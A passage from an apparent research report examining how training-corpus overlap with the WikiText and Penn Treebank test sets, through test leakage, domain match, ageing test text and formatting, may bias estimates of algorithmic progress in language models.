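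OpenAI built WebText from pages linked on Reddit in posts with at least three more upvotes than downvotes. It contained about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, and no links from after December 2017. OpenAI removed all Wikipedia pages because many test sets draw on Wikipedia, and keeping them would have complicated the analysis. WebText therefore had almost no text from the same source as WikiText, though it did include encyclopedia-like pages and passages that other websites had quoted or copied from Wikipedia. Radford and colleagues inspected the matches between WebText and the test sets and found that many were common phrases, but many longer ones came from duplicated text.

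OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText, has about 8.7 billion tokens, more than 80 times as many as WikiText-103's training set. But WebText contained only about a quarter as many of the WikiText-103 test 8-grams as that training set did. For the Penn Treebank, it contained a third as many as the benchmark's own training set. WebText had more n-gram overlap than the official training set only on WikiText-2, whose training set is tiny. It matched the domain of all three benchmarks less closely than their training sets did, even in formatting. For example, about one Penn Treebank token in 21 is an unknown-word marker, which occurs only 26 times in WebText.

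### Wikipedia returns

Wikipedia was back in a major training corpus within months. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes a series of Nvidia models trained on 174 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia, news, stories and OpenWebText. The developers wanted text from the same source as the WikiText-103 test set but not the test text itself, so they deleted the Wikipedia articles that appear in the test set and then removed near-duplicate documents. They found that at most 10.8% of the test set's 8-grams still occurred in their corpus. Since 9.09% already occur in the official WikiText-103 training set, they concluded that no test document remained in their corpus.

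They may well be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The average test article makes up 1.7% of the test set, and the two figures also differ by 1.7 points, so one leaked article could account for the gap. The contrast with WebText's 2.42% is more informative. Since the test articles had been removed, most of the overlap beyond WebText's level presumably came from reused paragraphs and stock phrasing in other Wikipedia articles. A Megatron model with 355 million parameters also scored a perplexity of 19.3 on WikiText-103, compared with 26.4 for a GPT-2 model with 345 million. However, Megatron's corpus was four times larger, and the two teams may have calculated perplexity differently.

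Ho and colleagues used Megatron-LM as a reference model when they compared the compute of matching models directly. That comparison starts after Wikipedia's return, so the return can't have inflated its estimate of progress, though later leakage could have. It gave a doubling time of 11.7 months, longer than the 6.1 months from the fitted law. One would expect this difference if Wikipedia's return had inflated the fitted law's estimate of progress, but Ho and colleagues had good reasons for putting little weight on the 11.7-month figure.

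OpenAI's GPT-3 had all four kinds of overlap with WikiText. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports that the developers deliberately included English Wikipedia in the training data, along with books, a larger WebText and a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They selected Common Crawl pages partly by their similarity to high-quality reference texts. They tried to remove overlaps with their test sets before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. After training, they instead flagged every test item that shared a 13-gram with the training data.

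The GPT-3 team found that four Wikipedia-based perplexity tests used by GPT-2's developers were almost entirely contained in GPT-3's training data. They couldn't extract a reliable clean portion, so they published no scores for these tests. Their search also flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension tests. The team considered this fairly harmless because the corpus contained the source passages but not the questions and answers. That reasoning doesn't apply to perplexity tests, where the source passage is the whole test.

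"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" kept the Penn Treebank because it predates the modern internet. GPT-3's perplexity on it was 20.5, against 35.8 for GPT-2. An old dataset can still enter a training corpus if someone uploads it to a public website and a crawler collects it. However, the Penn Treebank's overlap with WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, was only 0.88%, which suggests that little of the text had reached the web pages in WebText. A full copy would have matched about half of the 13-grams, so a search could hardly have missed it. GPT-3's training data surely included a great deal of newspaper prose, the same genre as the Penn Treebank, but nothing suggests that it included much of the 1989 Wall Street Journal.

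Withholding the WikiText scores also affected the historical record. When a developer finds severe leakage and doesn't report the score, the inflated score stays out of the data unless someone later runs the same model on WikiText and reports the result.

### What audits of open corpora found

OpenAI never released WebText or GPT-3's training data, so outsiders have had to study public corpora. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, which Google made by filtering the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl down to 156 billion tokens. Wikipedia and several newspapers are among the 25 websites that supply the most text to C4, although nobody added Wikipedia deliberately. A web crawl includes Wikipedia unless someone removes it, as OpenAI did for WebText.

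Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact matches with test items, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. They did not test WikiText or the Penn Treebank. The closest dataset they tested was QNLI, which asks whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a given question. C4 contains 53.6% of QNLI's sentences but only 1.8% of its questions, so even a web corpus built without a Wikipedia download can contain more than half of a sample of Wikipedia sentences. Longer texts match less often. In a collection of summaries of online posts, C4 contains 24.9% of the short summaries but only 1.9% of the long ones, so one can't assume that it contains half of WikiText's test articles in full.

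For the Penn Treebank, the age of the pages matters more. Dodge and colleagues estimate from a sample of a million URLs that 92% of C4's pages date from 2011 to 2019. C4 contains plenty of news, but it was written a generation after the test text.

Later corpora usually included Wikipedia by design. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a public corpus of 825 gibibytes from 22 sources, in which Wikipedia receives three passes for every one over ordinary web pages. *BloombergGPT* (2023), on a language model for finance, notes that the Pile and C4 both contain outdated copies of Wikipedia. Its developers trained on both and added a fresh copy from July 2022. The training data could therefore include at least three versions of a long-standing article, each of a different age. None would be identical to the WikiText version, but a model could learn most of that version's sentences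 from any of them. N-gram overlap doesn't measure this repetition. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) analysed ten corpora, including C4 and the Pile, and found that duplicates were very common. It also found test items from several benchmarks.

A test set made from Wikipedia is likely to leak into any other corpus made from Wikipedia. *Infini-gram* (2024) searched two corpora for documents with at least 80% of their 13-grams in the Pile's held-out sets, which are random slices of the Pile reserved for validation and testing. It flagged 45,052 of the Pile's own Wikipedia training documents (0.3%) and 21,973 Wikipedia documents (0.07%) in RedPajama, a separately compiled corpus. These percentages are shares of the training corpus, and a small share of a training corpus can cover much of a test set. Each of the two held-out sets contains 0.1% of the Pile, so together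 they should hold something like 34,000 Wikipedia documents, fewer than the number flagged in the Pile's training data.

Some of these counts also seem to depend on formatting. The same search flagged 53,195 documents in RedPajama's copy of C4 but none of RedPajama's 476 million other Common Crawl documents. Because C4 also comes from Common Crawl, the larger collection probably had some overlap that the search missed.

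By contrast, the audit by Oh and colleagues found few long verbatim overlaps for text that isn't from Wikipedia. They searched OpenWebText and about 300 billion tokens drawn from the Pile for five collections of prose used in psychologists' reading experiments, including newspaper editorials, chapters of a novel and short magazine passages. Only one collection, of short passages, had any items that appeared in full in both corpora, and most of those occurred fewer than ten times. In the Pile, shared stretches of more than 100 tokens occurred at most twice. Most of these texts were available online, so being online doesn't guarantee that a text ends up in a training corpus. The Penn Treebank's newspaper stories are probably more like the editorials in this respect than like Wikipedia articles.

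### Educational text and resemblance without copying

Developers have more recently filtered web pages for educational value. FineWeb-Edu, released in 2024, is a prominent example. Such a filter could bring a corpus closer to an encyclopedia without adding a single Wikipedia page, and n-gram overlap would barely change. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, propose a measure that can detect this. They compare only how often each word occurs. If $Q(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$ in the test and $P(w)$ its frequency in the corpus, the unigram cross-entropy is

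$$\text{UCE}(Q,P) = -\sum_{w} Q(w)\log_2 P(w).$$

It is lowest when words occur in the same proportions in the corpus and the test. One extra bit halves the geometric mean of the probabilities that the corpus gives the test's words.

Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, another filtered web corpus. For 3.36-billion-parameter models trained on 60 billion tokens, the ranking of the corpora by unigram cross-entropy matched their ranking by accuracy on all eight question-answering tests. FineWeb-Edu was closest to the science and school-exam questions. It was further than C4 from tests about everyday situations, and the model trained on it did worse on them. So an educational filter doesn't bring a corpus closer to every test text.

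They did not measure WikiText or the Penn Treebank. By analogy, FineWeb-Edu should match WikiText's Wikipedia articles better than unfiltered web text does, but it could match the Penn Treebank's financial news better or worse. FineWeb-Edu does not affect the historical estimate by Ho and colleagues, since their models end in 2023, but it could affect an update that adds newer models.

### When overlap rose and when it fell

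Domain match with WikiText depends heavily on how much Wikipedia a model read:

| Training text | Wikipedia's share of training | Amount of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103's own training set | 100% | 0.1 billion tokens |
| WebText (GPT-2) | none, apart from text on other sites | none, apart from text on other sites |
| GPT-3's mixture | 3% | 3 billion tokens, 3.4 passes |
| The Pile | 1.5% | 6.4 gibibytes, 3 passes |
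| BloombergGPT's mixture | 3.35%, plus the older copies | 24 billion tokens, plus the older copies |

After GPT-2, domain match recovered when measured by the amount of Wikipedia text, but Wikipedia's share of the training corpus never came close to its starting level. GPT-3 had nearly 30 times as much Wikipedia text as a network trained on WikiText-103. The amount is probably the better guide for large models. A capable model can recognize encyclopedia text after a few sentences of context and predict accordingly, so the other 97% of GPT-3's training text does little harm. A small recurrent network has less capacity to learn several styles at once, so the share may matter more.

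WikiText leakage was already present in the official WikiText-103 training set, fell with WebText, and rose sharply in corpora that included Wikipedia without removing the test articles. The growth of the web crawls probably added less leakage than the inclusion of Wikipedia. Training data matched the Penn Treebank's domain less closely after developers moved to web text, although the growing volume of news partly offset this. There is no sign in the record of large-scale Penn Treebank leakage.

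The premise under test, however, is about models with the same number of parameters and the same amount of training text. Networks trained on an official training set used at most 103 million tokens, while web-trained models used billions, so these comparisons rarely include models from both groups. The official sets were the same every year, so overlap couldn't change among models trained on them. Among web-trained models, overlap with WikiText rose after GPT-2, mostly in a single step in 2019 and 2020. The premise is therefore true for WikiText among web-trained models, but there is little evidence for it for the Penn Treebank.

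The difference between the groups affects the fit through corpus size. The smallest corpora match the test set's domain better, which makes progress look faster, but leakage grows with corpus size, which makes progress look slower. On balance, the pattern on WikiText leans toward overestimating progress, even though domain match fell during part of the period. The size of the error depends on how many models of each type are in the data and how much the overlap lowered their losses.

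Whether a change of corpus counts as bias also depends on what the estimate is supposed to measure. If it should measure only the contribution of methods, meaning network design and training procedure, every change of corpus is a potential bias. The move from official training sets to WebText hides part of the progress in methods, and the return of Wikipedia adds progress that methods didn't make. Even the gain from a data filter that makes a model better at all kinds of text would count as an error.

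If the estimate is supposed to cover all gains beyond compute, including better data, it should include the gain from such a filter. It should still exclude the gain from leaked test passages, because they improve the score on those passages and hardly anything else. When Wikipedia is added back to the training data, the estimate should include only the gain that carries over to other writing.

Kim and colleagues found that gains from domain match can be narrow. They ranked DCLM's documents by how well their words matched seven question-answering tests, then trained models on equal amounts of text from progressively smaller top portions of the ranking. Accuracy on the seven tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in unigram cross-entropy, but accuracy on four other tests showed no trend. A researcher who looked only at the seven tests would have concluded that the selection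 had improved the training data in general.

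## How much overlap lowers perplexity

Overlap must also lower test loss noticeably to bias efficiency estimates. Researchers have measured the effect of domain match by training the same network on different corpora, and the effect of leakage by planting test passages in the training text.

### The same network on three corpora

The most direct figures for WikiText come from Gao and colleagues, who tested the Pile as training text by training three 1.3-billion-parameter models with a design based on GPT-3's. They trained one on the Pile, one on the English part of CC-100 (a filtered selection of Common Crawl pages), and one on Common Crawl pages filtered only by language. They cut each corpus to about 40 gigabytes and used a 13-gram filter to remove test text.

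The Pile network scored a perplexity of 5.59 on WikiText, the CC-100 network 8.27 and the third network 11.75. These figures are per token of GPT-2's tokenizer, which breaks rarer words into pieces, so they look lower than the per-word scores that older papers report. The gap between the first two is

$$\ln 8.27 - \ln 5.59 = 2.11 - 1.72 = 0.39 \text{ nats.}$$

If perplexity falls 10% a year, that counts as 3.7 years of algorithmic progress, or about 160 times more compute. The gap between the Pile and the unfiltered pages is 0.74 nats, which counts as seven years.

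The networks had nearly the same amount of training text. Forty gigabytes of the Pile is about 11.7 billion GPT-2 tokens, while the same amount of ordinary web text is about 9.2 billion, because the Pile's code and mathematics need more tokens per byte. Using the constants fitted for Chinchilla, as quoted in *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025), the extra tokens would lower the loss by only about 0.04 nats. Gao and colleagues don't give the number of training steps, so one network could have trained for longer than another, though nothing suggests this.

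Adding Wikipedia alone would probably have lowered the loss by less than 0.39 nats. If the 40-gigabyte sample kept the Pile's proportions, it held about 145 million tokens of Wikipedia, only a little more than WikiText-103's training set. The rest included books, research papers, court opinions, patents and code, some of which may have made the network better at predicting text in general. The corpora may also have differed in how clean they were. A 13-gram filter can also miss edited copies of test passages, so some leakage may have remained.

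Two other tests help to separate these possibilities. Gao and colleagues scored the networks on LAMBADA, whose passages come from novels, counting only the last token of each passage. They also scored them on a held-out sample of the Pile's Wikipedia articles. They give the Wikipedia results in bits per byte, the total loss in bits divided by the text's length in bytes. Multiplying by $\ln 2$ and dividing by the number of tokens per byte, which is 0.2373 for Wikipedia, gives the loss per token. In perplexity, the results are:

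| Training corpus | WikiText | Other Wikipedia articles | LAMBADA, last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 5.59 | 13.7 | 12.78 |
| CC-100 | 8.27 | 31.5 | 11.78 |
| Common Crawl, filtered only by language | 11.75 | 20.0 | 19.84 |

On LAMBADA, the model trained on the Pile did slightly worse than the one trained on CC-100, even though the Pile contains many books. Its advantage on WikiText did not carry over to fiction, as we would expect if that advantage came mainly from domain match. The Pile model also beat the model trained on unfiltered pages by 0.74 nats on WikiText and 0.44 on LAMBADA, so much of that WikiText gain could be a general improvement. LAMBADA is a limited check because it scores only one token per passage.

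Noise in the training text probably doesn't explain the gap between the Pile and CC-100 either. Subramanyam and colleagues trained small networks on text with seven levels of added noise and found that loss rose predictably, which they model as a reduction in the effective size of the corpus. With Chinchilla's constants, the whole penalty for having only 40 gigabytes of text is about 0.65 nats. To remove 0.39 nats of that, the Pile would have to act like a corpus about 25 times larger than CC-100. That's hard to believe, because CC-100's makers had already filtered their text. However, the constants come from a different corpus and may not transfer well.

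The Wikipedia column shows how imprecise such comparisons are. The CC-100 network's loss was 0.35 nats lower than that of the network trained on unfiltered pages on WikiText, but 0.45 nats higher on the Pile's Wikipedia articles. Gao and colleagues suggest that CC-100's filter caused the network's poor results on the Pile. A language model trained on Wikipedia scored each page, and the filter dropped pages with very high or very low perplexity, which removed the pages most like Wikipedia as well as those least like it. This could explain the poor result on the Pile's articles, but not the good one on WikiText. WikiText's articles are also longer, averaging about 4,100 tokens against the Pile's 270, so a network has much less preceding text to use when predicting the Pile's articles. Changing the corpus can evidently move the loss on Wikipedia text by several tenths of a nat, but the size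 and even the sign of the change can depend on which articles are in the test.

### Why more scale doesn't remove a mismatch

If the effect of domain match faded as networks grew, it would matter less for the newer models in the record. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, studied this with 528 networks, 88 for each of six corpora. The corpora ranged from educational web pages to program code, and the networks from 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For each network, they compared the loss on text from its own corpus, $L_0$, with its loss on text from another corpus, $L_1$, and fitted

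$$L_1 = K\,(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa} + E_{1|0}.$$

$E_0$ is the irreducible loss on the kind of text the network was trained on, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are constants for each pair of corpora. $E_{1|0}$ is the loss that would remain on the other text if the network were infinitely large and trained on infinite data from its training corpus.

Scale does not always make up for a mismatched corpus. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that $E_{1|0}$ could be much higher than the irreducible loss for a network trained directly on the other text, even for SlimPajama and the SmolLM corpus, which are broadly similar mixtures. Gains on the other text can also diminish as networks improve on their own corpus. As networks trained on ordinary web pages got better at predicting web pages, their loss on code fell by less and less.

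These floors are extrapolations, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that such quantities are hard to estimate. But the predictions from their curves were accurate for six larger networks, each with 3.3 billion parameters and 20 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit.

The augmented scaling law predicts the same limiting loss on WikiText for a network trained on web pages alone and for one trained on web pages and Wikipedia. If the later models are the ones trained on Wikipedia, the date terms can account for the difference between the actual limits.

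The 3.3-billion-parameter networks also show how much the corpus matters when size and compute are equal. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the prediction that a network trained on a new corpus would have the same test loss as one trained on FineWeb-Edu. The prediction was off by an average of 9.2% on HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, and by 24.8% on a set of easy science questions. By comparison, Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with a 5.4% reduction in loss. These errors overstate the differences between ordinary corpora, because one of the five alternatives to FineWeb-Edu was all code and another was mathematical and scientific text.

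### Does the effect depend on the method?

The argument's second premise is that overlap lowers the loss whatever the method. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that this holds across methods in *LLMs on the Line*. They assembled more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training) and looked for anything that changed the relation between a network's losses on different texts. Their own networks were a 417-million-parameter transformer and a 420-million-parameter Mamba model, each trained on several corpora. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones, as a transformer does. They measured loss in bits per byte so that different tokenizers wouldn't distort the comparison.

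Changing the corpus moved the curve a lot. Switching from a transformer to Mamba barely moved it, as did changing the tokenizer, model size, context length or optimizer settings. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile had a small but visible effect. The exception to the tokenizer result was that some networks trained elsewhere deviated from the expected curve, possibly because they were built differently.

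If two networks train on the same corpus and have the same loss on one text, they should have roughly the same loss on another, even if their designs differ. A better method mostly lowers the loss on both texts, moving a network along the curve that relates the two losses. Training on a corpus closer to one of the texts moves the network to a different curve, with a lower loss on that text for the same loss on the other. If a later model beats an earlier one on WikiText by far more than it does on unrelated writing, a likely reason is that the later model's training corpus is closer to WikiText.

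A network's design could still affect its efficiency, because the curves show how two losses are related but not how much compute a network needed to reach a given point. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used web text and question-answering tests, not WikiText or the Penn Treebank.

Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) included both historical texts in *Paloma*, a benchmark built from 16 sources. They trained six one-billion-parameter networks, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different corpus. They kept the vocabulary and training settings the same, and deleted every training document that contained a paragraph from any test set not made of code. The three networks trained only on Common Crawl did worse overall than the three whose corpora also included curated sources such as Wikipedia and academic papers. The benchmark somewhat favours the second group, because most of its text comes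 from outside Common Crawl.

Their most extreme result shows that format can matter more than subject. The same network could have a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection of research papers and 14 on another with overlapping subjects, a difference of about ten nats per token. The first collection contained a lot of LaTeX, the code scientists use for typesetting, and filtering had probably removed nearly all such text from the training corpus.

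The Penn Treebank's formatting is a milder case. A network trained on ordinary web pages has to infer its conventions from the preceding test text. These conventions involve very common tokens, which have a large influence on perplexity. Magnusson and colleagues found that about 5% of the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total loss of one seven-billion-parameter network.

### Planting copies of the test text

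Leakage affects fewer tokens than domain match does, but it can lower their loss much further. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) compares networks trained on the original C4 with networks trained on deduplicated versions. All the networks had similar perplexities on held-out passages with no near-copy in the training text, but those trained on the original C4 had clearly lower perplexities on passages that did have one. This held for both small networks and larger ones with 1.5 billion parameters.

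One form of deduplication also lowered the larger model's perplexity on a separate Wikipedia test set by almost three points. This drop came from better training data, not more overlap, so an estimate of progress that includes data quality should count it.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, controlled the number of copies. They used the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems with worked solutions. The set has 5,000 problems and about 1.4 million tokens. They trained networks of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter, and put between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set into the training text. For each number of copies $R$, they fitted the loss on the test solutions as

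$$L(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)},$$

where $C$ is training compute and $E(R)$ is the irreducible loss. Without any copies, $E$ was 3.594 nats. With 316 copies, it was 0.0347 nats, so a large enough network would recite the solutions almost perfectly.

Almost every network trained on even one copy of the test set had a loss below 3.594 nats, the limit that the fitted law predicts for uncontaminated training with infinite compute. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that contamination can lower loss more than infinite compute can, provided the law holds at any scale. That is a big assumption, because they fitted the law's three constants to five networks, none larger than 344 million parameters. A loss of 3.594 nats is a perplexity of 36, and a much larger network would surely do better on mathematical solutions without having trained on them. The result shows that one copy greatly lowered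 the loss of these small networks, but not how much compute would have the same effect in a large one.

Other researchers have found single copies much harder to detect. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 20.2 billion tokens, of which 20 million came from test sets. A statistical test failed to detect the test sets that appeared only once. But the test checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the test items in their original order than in a shuffled order. A single copy could help the model predict each item somewhat better without producing that difference, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

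### Copies, model size and later training

The loss on a leaked passage keeps falling as the number of copies grows. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, networks trained on ten or fewer copies solved almost no problems, but scores jumped at around 100 copies. Perplexity is more sensitive than these scores because it improves whenever the right token becomes more probable, even if the network still wouldn't produce it.

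The highest copy counts bear little resemblance to historical leakage. In the largest network's training text, 316 copies made up about 6% of the total. GPT-3's training made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, so the relevant range is probably a handful of copies, plus any on other websites.

Deduplicating a corpus doesn't fully remove the most repeated passages. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that deduplication reduced memorization of passages that originally occurred up to about 100 times, but not of passages that occurred more often. The paper suggests that any practical method of finding duplicates misses some near-copies.

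Larger networks benefited more from any given number of copies, even though the copies made up a smaller share of their training text, which grew in proportion to network size. Some of the effect of leakage will therefore appear in the augmented scaling law as an effect of model size instead of date.

Training on more new text weakens the effect of overlap. Schaeffer and colleagues extended training to as much as 16 times the original length without adding copies of the test set. Networks trained with no copies improved, but heavily contaminated networks got worse at predicting the test set. The 34-million-parameter networks began to worsen instead of improve at 32 copies, and the 93-million-parameter networks did so at one. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that larger networks lose their advantage more readily. But the larger networks may simply have had more to lose, since they had gained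 more from each copy.

Schaeffer and colleagues also describe the earlier experiments in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), which used models of up to 1.6 billion parameters and seven multiple-choice tests. A single training run included different parts of the tests, repeated different numbers of times. There too, the effect of contamination shrank as training on new text continued. Two models with identical leakage can therefore benefit from it by different amounts if one trained for longer. *Hubble* (2025) describes a set of models built to study this, with inserted passages that vary in how many times and when they appear during training.

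Leakage and domain match can also work against each other, so their effects can't simply be added. Schaeffer and colleagues further trained their networks on MATH's training problems, which come from the same source as the test problems. This lowered the test loss for networks trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set and raised it for networks trained on more. The extra training made most of the networks better at unfamiliar problems, but it also made them forget the test solutions.

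Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the benefit of leakage carries over to other text by rephrasing the problems or changing their numbers. The contaminated networks then solved practically none of them, which suggests pure memorization. But the uncontaminated networks also solved practically none, so the test could hardly have detected a small general benefit. It also didn't measure how far leakage lowers the loss on a reworded passage, which matters for WikiText because many of the leaked articles are later revisions.

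### Leaked passages compared with domain match

The effect of leakage on the average loss is easy to calculate. If a share $f$ of the test tokens is leaked, and the loss on those tokens falls from $\ell_{\text{clean}}$ to $\ell_{\text{leaked}}$, the average falls by

$$\Delta L = f\,(\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{leaked}}).$$

Suppose that 3% of the test tokens are leaked and their loss falls from 3.0 to 1.0. The average loss then falls by $0.03 \times 2.0 = 0.06$ nats, which lowers perplexity by about 6%. That counts as seven months of progress, or 2.2 times more compute. The table gives the reduction in average loss, in nats, for other cases:

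| Share of test tokens leaked | Loss on them falls by 0.1 | by 0.5 | by 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (one WikiText article) | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 3% | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.06 |
| 20% (12 articles) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 100% (all 60 articles) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Models that look up text while making predictions suggest how large the drop can be at most. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) reports that RETRO, a transformer that retrieves related passages from a database, exploits leaked text more than ordinary transformers do, though it also predicts unseen text better. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) grouped test tokens by how many tokens in a row, up to and including the one being predicted, matched a retrieved passage. Once five tokens in a row matched, the loss was 6% of the loss on tokens with no match.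 At that rate, a loss of 3.0 nats would fall to 0.18, and leakage of 3% of the text would lower the average loss by 0.085 nats. An ordinary network relies on what it retained from training, so it should normally gain less.

The 0.39-nat gap between the Pile and CC-100 is more than six times the 0.06 nats in the example. Leakage would have to lower the loss by two nats on about a fifth of the test text to match that gap. Domain match therefore probably has a larger effect than leakage for models whose developers removed the test articles.

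Leakage could be just as important when a corpus includes nearly all the test articles, as a full copy of Wikipedia does. If each leaked token's loss fell by only 0.1 nats, the average loss would fall by nearly as much, more than in the 3% example.

OpenAI's models allow a rough estimate of both effects together, since GPT-3 trained on Wikipedia and GPT-2 didn't. Gao and colleagues scored both on held-out samples from the Pile, including Wikipedia articles and two kinds of ordinary web page. GPT-3 had probably trained on most of those Wikipedia articles. Converted from bits per byte, the drops in loss per token are:

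| Change of model | Wikipedia | Pages linked on Reddit | Common Crawl pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest to largest GPT-2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Largest GPT-2 to smallest GPT-3 tested | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Smallest to largest GPT-3 tested | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Within the GPT-2 family, making the network larger reduced loss about as much on Wikipedia as on web pages. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, loss fell by 0.14 to 0.22 nats more on Wikipedia than on web pages, depending on which web pages are used for comparison. From the smallest to the largest GPT-3, this difference grew by a further 0.11 to 0.17 nats. The total extra drop for the largest model is 0.25 to 0.39 nats, which counts as 2.4 to 3.7 years of progress.

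If larger networks retain more of what they train on, the extra gain should grow with size. But GPT-3 also trained on much web text, possibly including some of these web pages, so the comparison may understate the effect. The two families also differ in ways that may not affect all texts equally, such as how much preceding text they can use. Still, even the smallest GPT-3 model's extra gain is close to the 0.2 nats assumed in the invented record, where a single change of corpus produced a quarter of the measured yearly progress.

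## Ageing test texts and changing scoring rules

A perplexity score also depends on the test text and the scoring method. The Penn Treebank's newspaper stories date from 1989, so the time gap between training text and test text grows with each new web crawl. Over the same period, researchers changed which benchmark they reported and how they calculated scores from a model's probabilities.

### Text from another time

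In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how much worse language models predict text written after their training data. They trained pairs of 287-million-parameter networks on corpora of equal size. One corpus in each pair contained only text from before October 2017, while the other included articles from 2018 and 2019. They then scored both networks on other articles from those two years.

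| Test text, 2018–2019 | Perplexity, training text includes the test period | Perplexity, training text ends earlier | Difference in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 0.06 |
| A larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 0.15 |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 21.38 | 23.07 | 0.08 |

The difference was larger for later test articles and grew fastest for names and numbers. A network with 448 million parameters had lower perplexity overall, but the difference grew just as quickly for it.

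Those networks had to predict text from after their training period, whereas a web-trained model tested on the Penn Treebank must predict text from before its training period. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested both directions with four 1.5-billion-parameter models, trained on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They trained each model further on five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers, then tested it on examples from different years. Scores fell by an average of 0.4 points for each year of gap in either direction, but less steeply when the test was older than the training text. Longpre and colleagues warn that older tests may underestimate newer models. They measured task scores, though, which may not change in step with loss.

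Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured loss. For each of three web corpora, they trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year's pages, starting with 2013. If $L(s,t)$ is the loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on text from year $s$, the excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t).$$

The subtraction removes differences in how hard each year's text is to predict. Excess loss grew smoothly with the time gap between training and test text in both directions. Again it grew more slowly when the training text was later, perhaps because people keep writing about the past.

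These results support the existence of a penalty for old test texts, but they can't establish its size for the Penn Treebank. The widest gap that Thomas and colleagues could test was 12 years, while the Penn Treebank is more than 20 years older than most pages in C4. Some of the change they measured also has little to do with language, because Common Crawl widened its coverage in 2017 and the number of websites in the corpora doubled or tripled.

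WikiText ages too, because Wikipedia's editors keep changing the articles. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses a method from Cheng and colleagues (2024) that scores a model on versions of a text from different months. The month with the lowest relative perplexity is an estimate of the model's effective knowledge cutoff. A model trained on a 2022 copy of Wikipedia should therefore predict the 2022 versions of articles best, which puts it at a disadvantage on WikiText, whose versions have stayed the same since 2016. That disadvantage is probably small compared with the benefit of having trained on a near-copy of the article.

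If each extra year of gap adds $\tau$ nats to the loss, a yearly gain of $\gamma$ from better methods looks like $\gamma-\tau$, and later models look less efficient than they are. With $\tau = 0.01$, for example, a true gain of 0.115 nats a year would appear as 0.105, and a doubling time of 5.6 months would appear as 6.1.

In practice, the penalty is closer to a single step. A network trained on the Penn Treebank's own training set has no gap in age between its training and test text, whether developers trained it in 2012 or 2022. The gap appears when developers switch to web text, and then widens by only a year each year. The switch also brought much larger corpora, so the fit will attribute part of the penalty to corpus size, which raises the estimated rate of progress. The penalty can therefore bias a result stated in compute in either direction.

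It also applies fully to only a few models. Ho and colleagues count only about 2% of their models as trained on neither the benchmark's training set nor its test set. But a few large models at the end of the record can still influence the slope.

### The Penn Treebank's unusual format

Mikolov and colleagues' processing created a second mismatch. They lowercased words, replaced numbers and rare words, and turned each line break into an end-of-sentence marker, according to NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a public list of published scores. A network trained on the benchmark's own training set is trained only on text in this format, and it predicts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, all of which can occur in the test.

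A web-trained model also assigns some probability to capital letters, digits and commas, which cannot occur in the test text. If it assigns them 10% of its probability at every position, its loss rises by $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ nats, which would cancel a year of algorithmic progress at the measured rate.

The unknown-word marker could cost more. It makes up 4.8% of the tokens, so a network that knows only this base rate has a loss of $-\ln 0.048 = 3.04$ nats on each marker. If a web-trained model gives the marker a probability of 0.001, its loss there is 6.91 nats. The average over the whole text then rises by

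$$0.048 \times (6.91 - 3.04) \approx 0.19 \text{ nats.}$$

This penalty probably doesn't last long for large models, since they can pick up the format from earlier test text. Lazaridou and colleagues studied a similar effect with words that were rare or absent in the training text but common in the test. The perplexity was 695 at a word's first appearance in an article. At the second, it was 76 if the first appearance was still in the network's context, and 2,719 if it wasn't.

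The format therefore penalizes web-trained models in one step, and the penalty should shrink as later models get better at using context. This makes progress in predicting ordinary English look too slow when the penalty first appears and too fast as it shrinks.

### Which benchmark covers which years

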